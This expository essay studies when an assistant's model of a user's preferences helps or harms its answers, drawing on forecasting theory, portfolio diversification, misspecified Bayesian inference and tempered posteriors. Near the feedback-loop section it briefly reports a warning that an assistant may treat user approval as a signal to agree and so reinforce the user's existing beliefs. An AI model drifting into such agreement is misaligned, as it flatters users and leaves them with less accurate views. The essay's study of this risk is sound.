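The *break-even accuracy* is the share of departures from the default that must be right for the user model to do as well as the default. If a right departure gains as much as a wrong one loses, the break-even accuracy is 50%, and the assistant in the brief-or-detailed example fell short of it with 46%. If a wrong departure loses four times as much as a right one gains, the break-even accuracy is 80%.

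A user model can help or hurt only when it leads the assistant to depart from the default, because otherwise the assistant does the same thing with or without it. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015), a paper on comparing forecasts, describes a bet with the same structure. Someone who doesn't bet gets zero whatever happens, so a forecast can make or lose them money only through the bets it leads them to place.

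Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 technical questions, and by default it explains the jargon. Skipping the explanation gains 1 point if the user already knows the terms and loses 4 if not. The user model leads the assistant to skip it 50 times, and 35 of those users know the terms. The assistant keeps the explanation for the other 950 users, and 930 of them need it. The user model is right about 965 users, while assuming that everyone needs the explanation would be right about only 945. But skipping the explanation gains 35 points and loses 60, so the more accurate policy leaves users worse off by 25 points, because only 70% of the skips were right and breaking even required 80%.

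### When only extreme predictions lead to a departure

The slope test and the break-even accuracy are more closely related than they look. Suppose the assistant can write a full report instead of its usual answer, and that the report is worth d − t more to the user than the usual answer. People who like long answers gain more from it, and t is the cost of waiting for it and reading it. The assistant writes the report whenever m is above t. This does better than never writing one if the users who get reports have real ideals that average more than t:

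$$E[d \mid m > t] > t$$

Each value of t is a separate decision, and the regret from a decision is how far its result falls short of what someone who knew d would have achieved. Ehm and colleagues prove that adding up the regret over all values of t, with equal weight on each, gives squared loss up to a constant factor. A slope above one half therefore guarantees that the user model has less total regret than the default, though it can still do worse at some thresholds.

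If d and m follow bell curves, we can work out where. Users with a prediction of m really average βm, and the average prediction beyond a threshold has a standard formula. Measuring the threshold z in standard deviations of the predictions, departures lose when

$$\beta\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)} < z$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. A high threshold turns out to be much more demanding than squared loss:

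| Calibration slope | Squared loss, compared with the default | Departures lose when the threshold is beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Worse | 0.46 standard deviations |
| 0.50 | Equal | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | Better | 1.66 |
| 0.90 | Better | 2.73 |
| 1.00 | Better | Never |

If the assistant in the single-signal example assumed a noise variance of 1.4 instead of 2, its slope would be 0.8. Its loss on answer length would be 0.69, barely worse than the best possible 0.67. Suppose, though, that a report is worth writing only for users whose ideal is at least 1.5. The assistant would write one for about 2% of users. Its predictions for those users average 1.76, but their real ideals average 1.41, which is below 1.5, so the reports do more harm than good.

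This happens because most predictions above a high threshold are only slightly above it. Here they average about 18% above it. A slope of 0.8 reduces every prediction by a fifth, which brings that average below the threshold. With a low threshold, users near it would still be poor candidates for a report, but users far above it would make up for them.

A case from Ehm and colleagues shows the same pattern without bell-curve predictions. They describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows the best forecast but in effect adds 1 to it or subtracts 1 from it at random. This forecaster has a slope of exactly one half and the same expected squared loss as one who always predicts the long-run average. But the unfocused forecaster does better when the threshold is within about 0.73 of the average, and worse when it is further away. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent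 scoring functions* (2021) gives an example of two forecasting systems, one better for decisions with a threshold above about 8 and the other better for decisions with a lower threshold.

A designer who knows which decision the user model will inform can test the model on that decision. But a profile in a chatbot's prompt may influence the length of one answer, the restaurants suggested in another and the medical warnings in a third. It would be useful to know when such a profile is safe for all of these uses.

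### Total Trust

Philosophers have asked nearly the same question about experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather choose using the expert's probabilities than pick a fixed option yourself. The paper calls this condition Value. Here, the expert is the user model and the generic default is one of the fixed options.

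Value is hard to check directly, since there are infinitely many possible decisions. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. Write X for any quantity that depends on the facts, and X̂ for the user model's estimate of it. Total Trust holds if, for every X and every threshold t,

$$E_P[X \mid \hat X \ge t] \ge t$$

Among all the cases where the user model puts a quantity X at t or more, the real average of X must be at least t. The condition covers every quantity, including −X, so where the model puts X at t or less, the real average of X can't be more than t.

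Suppose Total Trust fails, so that X actually averages less than t in the cases where the model's estimate is at least t. If the assistant can choose between X and a fixed payment slightly below t, it will take X in all of those cases and get less on average than the payment. When the payment is close enough to t, the assistant does worse overall than if it had always taken the payment. So whenever Total Trust fails, there is a decision in which a fixed option beats the model. Proving the converse, that Total Trust is enough for every decision, takes more work.

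Total Trust doesn't require exact calibration on the question at hand. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, there are four equally common kinds of user, and only the first two want brief answers. The user model correctly gives the first kind a 100% chance of wanting them and the fourth kind 0%. It doesn't distinguish the second kind from the third and gives both 60%, when the correct figure is 50%. The model still satisfies Total Trust, because two-thirds of the users it puts at 60% or more want brevity, as do only one-third of those it puts at 60% or less. Whatever the gain and loss from brief answers, an assistant that follows this model does at least as well as one that always writes briefly or one that never does.

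A model can have a better average score than the default and still do worse when it is used to make decisions. Adapting another of their examples, suppose 40% of users want brief answers. For half of all users, the model gives a 90% chance of wanting brevity, and 80% of them do. For the other half it gives 40%, and none of them do. On the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, the model scores 0.165 and the default belief of 40% for everyone scores 0.24, so the model is clearly more accurate. Now suppose that switching from the default to brief answers has a break-even accuracy of 85%. The model's 90% estimate favors switching for half of all users, but only 80% of them want brevity, so switching does worse than keeping the default.

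Dorst and colleagues find that such cases disappear only if we require the model to be more accurate on every reasonable way of scoring its estimates. For any single quantity, that requirement is equivalent to Total Trust. Squared error is only one of these scores, so a user model can do well on it and still be unsafe for some decisions.

The theorem covers decisions about anything, including bets on the user model's own predictions. If the model is certain what its own predictions are, trusting it on everything amounts to requiring exact calibration. A designer usually needs to trust the model only on a limited question, such as what length of answer the user wants. For limited questions, Dorst and colleagues had proved that Value implies Total Trust but only conjectured the reverse. For yes-or-no departures of the kind above, the reverse is easy to check, because the condition for a report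 to be worth writing is the same as the condition for Total Trust at that threshold.

If the distributions are normal, Total Trust about answer length requires a slope of at least 1. An underconfident model meets this requirement, but any overconfidence violates it, because a loss appears at some threshold, however remote. This seems too strict as a general rule for assistants, because a slope of 0.9 does harm only when departing from the default requires a prediction more than 2.73 standard deviations from the mean. Only about 3 users in 1,000 on each side have predictions that extreme, but they may be the ones for whom the assistant does something drastic.

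### Equal weights in finance

Investors have faced the same choice between a generic rule and an estimated optimum, and they have measured the results for decades. The generic rule divides money equally among N assets and uses no information about them. The alternative, from the economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 work, estimates each asset's average return, its volatility and how the assets move together, then calculates the best mix.

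DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio-optimization models with equal weights on seven datasets. No model was consistently better than equal weights on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. They calculated that the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. In practice, investors estimate these models from 60 or 120 months of data.

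The main cause was estimation error. An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), gives an example with two assets that each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. The estimates imply that this portfolio should return about 14%. Its true expected return is 8%, the same as with equal weights, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. An error of one percentage point has this effect because the method treats the estimate as exact.

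Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a formula for how much of the best possible Sharpe ratio the estimated portfolio achieves when there are many assets. Writing S for the best possible monthly ratio and T for the number of months of data, the fraction is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - N/T}{1 + (N/T)/S^2}}$$

They take S to be about 0.14, close to the S&P 500's, and assume that equal weights achieve 85% of it. For 25 assets, equal weights then do better unless there are more than 3,205 months of data, which is close to the earlier result. With 120 months of data, the formula implies that the estimated portfolio achieves only about 27% of the best possible ratio.

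*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weights can beat the estimated optimum while being far from the true one. As with answer length, giving the estimate only part of the weight can help. Yuan and Zhou find that mixing equal weights with an estimated portfolio beats equal weights alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data, but not when there are many. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), no mixing is necessary when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, because equal weights then already give the lowest possible variance.

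Estimated portfolios have done better on more recent data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. They found 19 cases in which a model had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than equal weights, compared with 5 in the original study, though no model beat equal weights systematically. They suggest that higher volatility explains the increase.

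Their results for a set of US industry portfolios show how far an estimated optimum can fall short. The Markowitz portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55. When they estimated it from the previous 120 months, the ratio was 0.06 after trading costs, while equal weights earned 0.22. The unstable estimates also led to enormous trading. When they used all the data accumulated so far instead of the last 120 months, the ratio rose to 0.39, well above that of equal weights.

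## Does more data about the user correct the error?

More data helped the investors in the last section because their main problem was estimation error. But if an assistant's user model is misspecified, more data can make its answers worse. As data accumulate, the model assigns a very high posterior probability to whichever preference best fits the user's behaviour under its own assumptions, even if the user wants something else.

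### What the posterior converges to

Suppose the assistant that chooses between brief and detailed answers can now see many messages from each user. As before, 40% of users want brief answers. Of the messages these users send, 90% are short, compared with 70% for users who want detail. The user model uses the correct figure for users who want brief answers, but uses 20% instead of 70% for users who want detail.

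A user who wants detail might send seven short messages and three long ones. Under the user model, someone who wants brevity is 73 times as likely to produce that record as someone who wants detail, so the assistant becomes 98% sure that this user wants brief answers. With the correct likelihood, it would put the chance at 13%.

Further messages only strengthen the mistake. The user model allows just two descriptions of this user, 90% short messages or 20%, and the real figure of 70% is a better match for 90%. The measure of closeness that matters here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

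$$D(P \,\|\, q_\theta) = E_P\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{q(x\mid\theta)}\right]$$

P(x) is the real probability that this user behaves in way x, and q(x | θ) is the user model's probability of x if the user's preference is θ. The divergence is zero if the two always agree and positive otherwise. This user's divergence is 0.15 for "wants brevity" and 0.58 for "wants detail".

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows why this measure governs the result. Bayes' rule multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum, and over many observations the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. After n observations, the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ are roughly

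$$\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} \; \exp\Big( n\,\big[D(P\,\|\,q_{\theta_2}) - D(P\,\|\,q_{\theta_1})\big] \Big)$$

In the example, each message multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by about 1.5 on average, and the prior soon stops mattering.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, with enough data, the posterior ends up confined to the parameters with the smallest divergence. If more than one parameter ties for smallest, the posterior may never settle. A user who kept about 58% of their messages short would fit both descriptions equally badly, and the assistant would keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

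More messages per user can raise the payoff before lowering it. With one message per user, the assistant satisfies 54 users in 100, as before. With five, it satisfies 65, which beats the default's 60, because it happens to require four short messages out of five before it gives brief answers, and many users who want detail send fewer than four. With a hundred, it gives almost everyone brief answers and satisfies about 40, while an assistant with the correct likelihood would satisfy nearly everyone.

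*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when the parameter is a continuous quantity, such as preferred length, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the closest-fitting value. The curve narrows as data accumulate, but its width depends on the noise the model assumes and may be wrong. In their example, the model assumes a noise variance of 1. If the real variance is 9, the model's 95% interval contains the closest-fitting value only 49% of the time, however much data there are. A more flexible model may not avoid the problem, since *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior also gathers around the closest fit in models with infinitely many parameters.

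### The closest fit and the best answer

The closest fit of a wrong model to a user's behaviour can still lead to the right decision if it is correct about the quantity that decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a worker who chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax and misunderstands the tax. If the worker thinks the tax takes a fixed share of income, the closest fit is the average tax rate. The rate on an extra pound is higher than that, so the worker works too hard. If the worker instead thinks the tax is a fixed charge plus a constant rate on every pound, the model is still wrong, but its closest fit has the correct rate on an extra pound at the worker's own income, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort.

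Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe fitting a bell curve to data that don't follow one. The closest-fitting curve has the correct mean and variance, whatever it will be used for, but it can understate the chance of a result six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They call that case "almost perversely extreme", since a moderate amount of data would reveal such a strange distribution. Their more realistic worry is a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails, which a reasonable amount of data might not reveal. An assistant that only needs the mean could use the fitted curve safely. One that takes a drastic step, such as writing a full report, for unusual users would depend on the tails, where the curve fits worst.

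### An error that every observation shares

Suppose an assistant estimates a user's ideal answer length d from several observations, each equal to d plus error. Part of the error is independent noise with variance 1. The rest, with variance 1.5, is the same in all the observations, perhaps because the user always types on a phone. The user model accounts for the independent noise but not the shared error.

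By Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the average of n observations by n/(n + 1). The loss formula for a single signal still applies if we replace the noise variance by 1.5 + 1/n, which gives a real expected loss of

$$\frac{1.5n^2 + n + 1}{(n+1)^2}$$

| Observations | Loss the assistant expects | Real loss | Loss with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
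| 1 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The user model does better than the default with one observation, equally well with two, and worse with three or more. Averaging more observations reduces the independent noise but not the shared error, while the assistant gives the average increasing weight. In the limit, its answer includes the full shared error, and its loss equals the variance of that error. With unlimited data, the user model therefore does worse than the default whenever that variance exceeds the variance among users. A model that accounted for the shared error would never give the average full weight, however many observations it had, and its loss would approach 0.6.

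No test on one user's data can reveal this fault. The observations scatter around their average exactly as the model predicts, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the closest fit is zero, but the fitted value is d plus the shared error. Comparing users can show that something is wrong, because their long-run averages have a variance of 2.5 where the model predicts 1. But the designer can't tell from the averages alone whether users differ more than expected or each user's data share an error. Telling these apart takes another kind of evidence, such as asking some users what length they prefer.

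### A good rule that never wins

A user model might also contain a long list of rules for predicting what a user wants, such as "brief on weekdays" or "detailed if the message contains a question mark". *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a case where one rule on the list is clearly the best, but Bayesian prediction stays worse than that rule even with unlimited data.

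In the most damaging version, the good rule is wrong in 20% of cases, at random. The list also contains infinitely many bad rules, each wrong in just under 36% of cases. Every bad rule is right in the easy cases and does no better than a coin toss in the hard ones, which make up about 72% of the total. Any particular bad rule will almost certainly fail some hard cases, but because there are infinitely many bad rules, one will have a perfect record by luck. After m cases, the search has to go through roughly 2^(0.72m) rules to find it.

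That rule starts with a tiny prior probability because it is far down the list. But the prior falls slowly enough along the list that the rule's perfect record outweighs it, since the good rule has got a fifth of the cases wrong. The lucky rule will get new cases wrong, but by then a rule further down has a perfect record. The posterior therefore moves from one lucky rule to the next, and the predictions for new cases stay wrong almost 36% of the time. Grünwald and Langford prove that a version of this also holds when the prediction averages over all the rules, weighted by the posterior.

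The model includes the false assumption that the best rule is equally likely to fail in every case. The posterior would converge on that rule if the assumption were true, but it doesn't, even when the rule has a prior probability of 99%.

This can't happen with a finite list of rules, so it can't affect a model that stores one of a few preferred lengths. A free-text profile allows a practically endless number of rules, although a language model reading the profile doesn't perform this calculation. Grünwald and Langford also show that a different selection method solves the problem. It adds a penalty to each rule's error rate, based on the rule's prior probability and the amount of data, and picks the rule with the lowest total. Each new lucky rule is so much further down the list that its penalty stays near 0.5, while the good rule's total falls towards 0.2.

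### Which biases do the most harm

A designer who can't remove every bias has to decide which to fix first. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) count one bias as less harmful than another if it gives a higher true expected payoff in every decision. With a single observation and two possible preferences, a bias meets this test if the belief it produces always lies between the correct posterior and the belief produced by the other bias. With many observations, the bias that was less harmful after one observation can become the more harmful of the two.

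To compare biases when the assistant has many observations, Frick and colleagues calculate an *efficiency index*, w. They find the mix of observations that would leave the assistant unable to tell the two preferences apart, then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how unusual that mix would be for users with each preference. The index is the smaller of the two results. If the bias is mild enough that the assistant eventually learns the truth, its chance of choosing wrongly after n observations shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−wn). With enough observations, the bias with the higher index therefore does less harm in any decision where the preference matters.

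For example, suppose that short messages make up 80% of the messages from users who want brevity and 20% from users who want detail. The assistant knows these figures but gives the two kinds of message the wrong weight, by raising the likelihood ratio of each to some power. Only the ratio of the two powers affects the index:

| Weight on short messages, relative to long ones | Efficiency index | Fall in the chance of error per message |
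|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.22 | 20% |
| 10% higher | 0.19 | 17% |
| Twice as high | 0.05 | 5% |
| More than four times as high | Learns the wrong answer for users who want detail | |

An assistant that gives every message a tenth of its proper weight, an extreme form of tempering, has the same index as a perfect one. In the long run it does better than an assistant that weights long messages correctly but gives short ones even 0.1% too much weight. Underweighting all messages equally makes the assistant learn more slowly but doesn't change which preference the evidence favours. Overweighting short messages relative to long ones moves the tipping point, so the assistant counts some records that favour detail as evidence for brevity.

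Correcting the error may take many messages, though. Starting from even odds, an assistant that weighs messages correctly needs three more short messages than long ones to become 95% sure that a user wants brevity. One that gives every message a tenth of its proper weight needs 22 more. With only one message, this underweighting does more harm than giving long messages their proper weight and short ones 10% too little. It does less harm once there are enough messages, but few users may send that many.

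The same analysis applies to the assistant at the start of this section, which gives short messages about six times their proper weight and long ones about twice theirs. If it gave both six times their proper weight, it would eventually learn what each user wants. Because it overweights short messages more, it reaches the wrong conclusion about users who want detail, and they would be better off if it learned more slowly.

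Frick and colleagues assume that observations are independent once we know the user's preference. Their result therefore doesn't cover shared errors, where the assistant overweights every observation equally and still ends up worse than the default.

### When the assistant shapes its own data

The discussion so far has assumed that the user behaves the same way whatever the assistant does. But users can react only to the answers they get. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which covers assistants that offer help unasked, points out that an assistant sees a rejection after a bad suggestion, but if it stays silent, it can't see whether the user needed help.

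Suppose the assistant chooses between brief and detailed answers and learns only from whether the user seems satisfied:

| | Satisfied with a brief answer | Satisfied with a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| User model, if the user wants brevity | 60% | 30% |
| User model, if the user wants detail | 20% | 90% |
| The real user | 60% | 90% |

If the assistant first guesses that this user wants brevity, it gives brief answers, and the user is satisfied 60% of the time, exactly as predicted. Each reaction makes the assistant surer of its guess, and it never discovers that detailed answers would have worked 90% of the time. If it had started with detailed answers, it would have become equally sure that the user wants detail. The first guess therefore determines which kind of answer the user keeps getting, and a wrong guess leads to 30 fewer satisfied reactions in every 100.

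Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. The assistant's behaviour must be the best according to its belief, and its belief must contain only the closest fits to the data that this behaviour produces. If σ(a) is the share of the time that it gives answer a, the closest fits are the values of θ that minimize

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\; D\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid a,\theta)\big)$$

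An answer that the assistant never gives has a weight of zero, so the data don't constrain what the assistant believes about it. In the example, always answering briefly and always answering in detail are both equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a misspecified learner's behaviour settles, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind.

Trying the other kind of answer now and then may not be enough to correct a misspecified model. In the example, "wants detail" becomes the closer fit only once detailed answers make up about 32% of the total. Below that, the brief answers produce more evidence for brevity than the detailed ones produce against it. The trials are still useful if someone evaluates the results without the user model. After a few dozen answers of each kind, a simple count of how often each kind satisfied the user would show the difference.

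Esponda and Pouzo's example of an instructor shows that people can make the same mistake even while trying both options. The instructor praises or criticizes students after a first performance, then watches a second. The two performances are in fact unrelated, so students who did badly tend to improve and those who did well tend to decline. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest, criticized students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and praised students decline by as much. An instructor whose model doesn't account for this regression to the mean concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts, and becomes too critical.

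Not every wrong model confirms itself. In another of their examples, a monopolist misjudges how sales depend on price. Always charging either the high or the low price produces data that favour the other, so the only equilibrium mixes the two.

Recommender systems often get feedback only on what they recommend. In a formal example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the platform learns a user's interest in an item only if it recommended the item. Its data become representative of one group of users after a few rounds, but this takes much longer for another group, which gets fewer recommendations at first. Evaluators can also miss the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that adding this feedback to the test data biases the evaluation too. In the example above, the user model would predict past reactions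 perfectly in a test.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) warns of, but does not measure, a loop in which a conversational assistant treats a user's approval as a signal to agree, and so increasingly reinforces what the user already believes. Experiments with personalized agents have shown a related loop. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compares agents that ask the user questions before acting with agents that receive corrections afterwards. Once the users' preferences changed, the agents that could only ask beforehand struggled to recover. They had high confidence in the outdated preferences and detected no ambiguity to ask about, so they stopped collecting the data that would have corrected them. Corrections after the action reached the agent however confident it was, but agents that relied on corrections alone made large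 mistakes at the start, before they had learned anything about the user.

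## Does giving the user's data less weight help?

Giving the user's data less weight helps when the assistant treats them as stronger evidence than they are. It doesn't help an assistant that infers from the data the opposite of what the user prefers, and it can hurt one that starts from a poor picture of the average user. The standard statistical method for reducing the weight is tempering, and the hard part is deciding how much to temper.

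### The tempered posterior

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

$$q_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto q(x \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta)$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At η = 0 the likelihood term equals 1 whatever the data, so the posterior is the population prior and the assistant gives the generic default. Values in between give the data part of their usual influence. For example, under the assistant's model in the last section, seven short messages and three long ones were 73 times as likely from a user who wants brevity as from one who wants detail. At η = 0.5 that ratio falls to √73, or about 8.5, and the assistant's probability that the user wants brevity falls from 98% to 85%.

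In the single-signal example, the assistant assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when the real variance is 2. Raising a bell-curve likelihood to the power η has the same effect as dividing η into the assumed variance, so the assistant behaves as if the variance were 0.25/η:

| Power η | Multiplier on the signal | Real expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
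| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0 (the default) | 0 | 1.00 |

The best power is the assumed variance divided by the real one, which here is 0.125. It does as well as a correct model, and any power between 0 and 0.5 beats the default on average. With a power of 0.125, the phone user from the opening example would get an answer at −0.625 instead of −1.5. Their loss would fall from 4 to 1.27, though the answer would still be further than the default from their ideal of +0.5.

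Few assistants have an η to adjust. An assistant that learns a short list of weights for each user from their choices has a likelihood that a designer could temper directly. But a chatbot that reads a profile in its prompt has no explicit likelihood, so the results in this section apply to it only by analogy. Telling it to "give the profile less weight" might change its answers a lot or not at all. Its closest equivalent to η is how far its answers move from the default when the profile is present, which a designer can measure but can't set exactly. The statisticians who developed tempering tried it on regressions, archaeological records and historical changes in word meanings, not on chatbots.

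### Capping the total weight

A fixed power is not enough when a user's observations share an error that the user model ignores. In the shared-error example, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss after ten observations from 1.33 to 1.14, which is still worse than the default. With unlimited data, the loss is 1.5 at either power. Twenty observations at half weight count as much as ten at full weight, so with enough data the assistant still becomes fully convinced. In this example, the user model does worse than the default once there are more than 4/η − 2 observations, which is two at η = 1, six at η = 0.5 and 38 at η = 0.1.

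The total weight of the data therefore needs a ceiling. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive one. They suppose that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of the data the model describes. Instead of updating on the recorded data exactly, they update on the fact that the uncorrupted data lie somewhere nearby, with nearness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the result a *coarsened posterior*. If the size of the corruption is unknown and has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with the power

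$$\eta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

With few observations, the weight ηₙ on each one is close to 1. As n grows, the total weight nηₙ approaches α but never exceeds it, so the data never count as more than α observations.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the success rate by about two percentage points. If the recorded rate is 51%, the ordinary posterior probability that the true rate is one half approaches zero as data accumulate, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour one half however long the experiment runs. If the recorded rate is 56%, both methods reject one half given enough data.

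The same formula fits the shared-error example exactly if α is 2/3, the independent noise variance divided by the shared one:

| Observations | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 0.5 | Capped power | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

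The correct cap counts a user's whole history as less than one independent observation. But the designer doesn't have to set it exactly. Any cap below four observations, which is six times the correct value, keeps the user model better than the default however much data arrives. The designer still needs some idea of how large the shared error is, and can't learn that from one user's data. Miller and Dunson say the main drawback of their method is that the posterior is sometimes vaguer than necessary, for example because the data are less corrupted than expected.

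### When ordinary Bayes fits the noise

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that, besides correcting overconfidence, tempering can keep a model from settling on bad predictions when good ones are available. The case resembles the earlier one in which a new lucky rule kept displacing the good rule, but it arises in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics.

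In the simplest version, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero, a flat line. The learner chooses among polynomial curves with up to 50 terms and starts with a substantial prior probability on the flat line. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally large everywhere.

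After 100 points, ordinary Bayes predicts a wavy curve that follows the noise, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the flat line and ought to help. It does well when it is given only the noisy points.

The trouble arises because Bayesian prediction averages over many curves, weighted by the posterior. No single curve in the model can express that the noise is tiny at x = 0 and large elsewhere, but an average of many wavy curves can, because its predictions can be narrow at zero and spread out elsewhere. The average therefore assigns a higher probability to the data than the flat line does, so Bayes' rule favours the wavy curves even though each one is a poor description. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In their main experiment, after about 90 points, the average was ahead of the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the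 model had been correct.

They show that when η is small enough, the tempered posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior from a different model that contains the truth. The usual guarantees then apply, and the posterior settles on the flat line, but learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η. How small η must be depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, find the same dependence in a much wider class of problems.

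Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose η from the data, with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List some powers to try. They used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the points that came before it.
3. Draw one parameter setting at random from that posterior and score how well it predicts the next point on its own. Use the average score over all possible draws.
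4. Add up the scores for each power, and choose the power with the lowest total loss.

This works because a random draw scores well only if most of the posterior is on settings that are good individually. The more obvious method of scoring the averaged prediction tends to choose a power close to 1, because hypercompression makes that prediction look good. For the same reason, treating η as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule failed badly in their tests.

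In the main experiment, y depended on four variables out of 50, and about half the points were again exactly zero. Ordinary Bayes used too many variables, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only with much more data, and even more slowly when there were 100 variables to choose from. SafeBayes soon found the right four, though it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected if half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. The zeros are artificial, and moving them or adding a little noise to them made the problem smaller. But in a preliminary report cited by Grünwald and van Ommen, Rianne de Heide found the same pattern in temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

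A user's history might contain something like those zeros. Messages such as "thanks" get a short reply that suits almost everyone, so a user model could predict these cases nearly perfectly and everything else badly. Such messages might mislead a user model in the same way, but this is only a guess.

### How to choose the power

SafeBayes takes a lot of computation because it refits the model for every data point and every candidate power. It can also give a different answer if the same data arrive in a different order.

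Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, offer a formula instead. They choose η so that one real observation, after tempering, is expected to provide as much information as one observation would if the model were correct. For a bell-curve model with an assumed noise variance of v, this gives

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{v + M}{S^2 + M}}$$

S² is the variance of the actual data, and M is the average squared distance between the data's mean and the values the prior allows. If the data are more scattered than the model predicts, η falls below 1.

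This formula isn't designed to give the best decision, and its result can be much worse. In the single-signal example, suppose the designer knows that the real noise variance is 2. For a user with average tastes, M is 1 and the formula gives η = 0.65. Using that η for everyone gives a loss of 1.12, which is better than 1.32 but still worse than the default. In the shared-error example, the formula leaves η close to 1 because the shared error doesn't add to the scatter of one user's observations.

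Another approach is to set aside some data and choose the power that gives the best predictions of them from the rest. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried this on their regression, scoring by the logarithm of the predicted probability worked terribly, while scoring by squared error gave predictions with low squared error.

In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) use held-out data to learn η together with other settings, such as one that controls the influence of outliers. They put a prior on these settings and update it on the held-out data, which shows how uncertain the choice is. In their simplest example, η affects the result only through the weight given to the average of the data, the same multiplier as in the answer-length examples. They offer one score for estimating a parameter and another for predicting new observations,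 because a value of η that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

For a user model, the choice of held-out data matters more than the choice of algorithm. If the held-out data are more messages from the same user, they contain the same error, and the assistant scores better by following it. The designer needs held-out evidence of what users want, such as the stated preferences of a sample of users. It would then make sense to choose one power for each kind of signal and apply it to all users.

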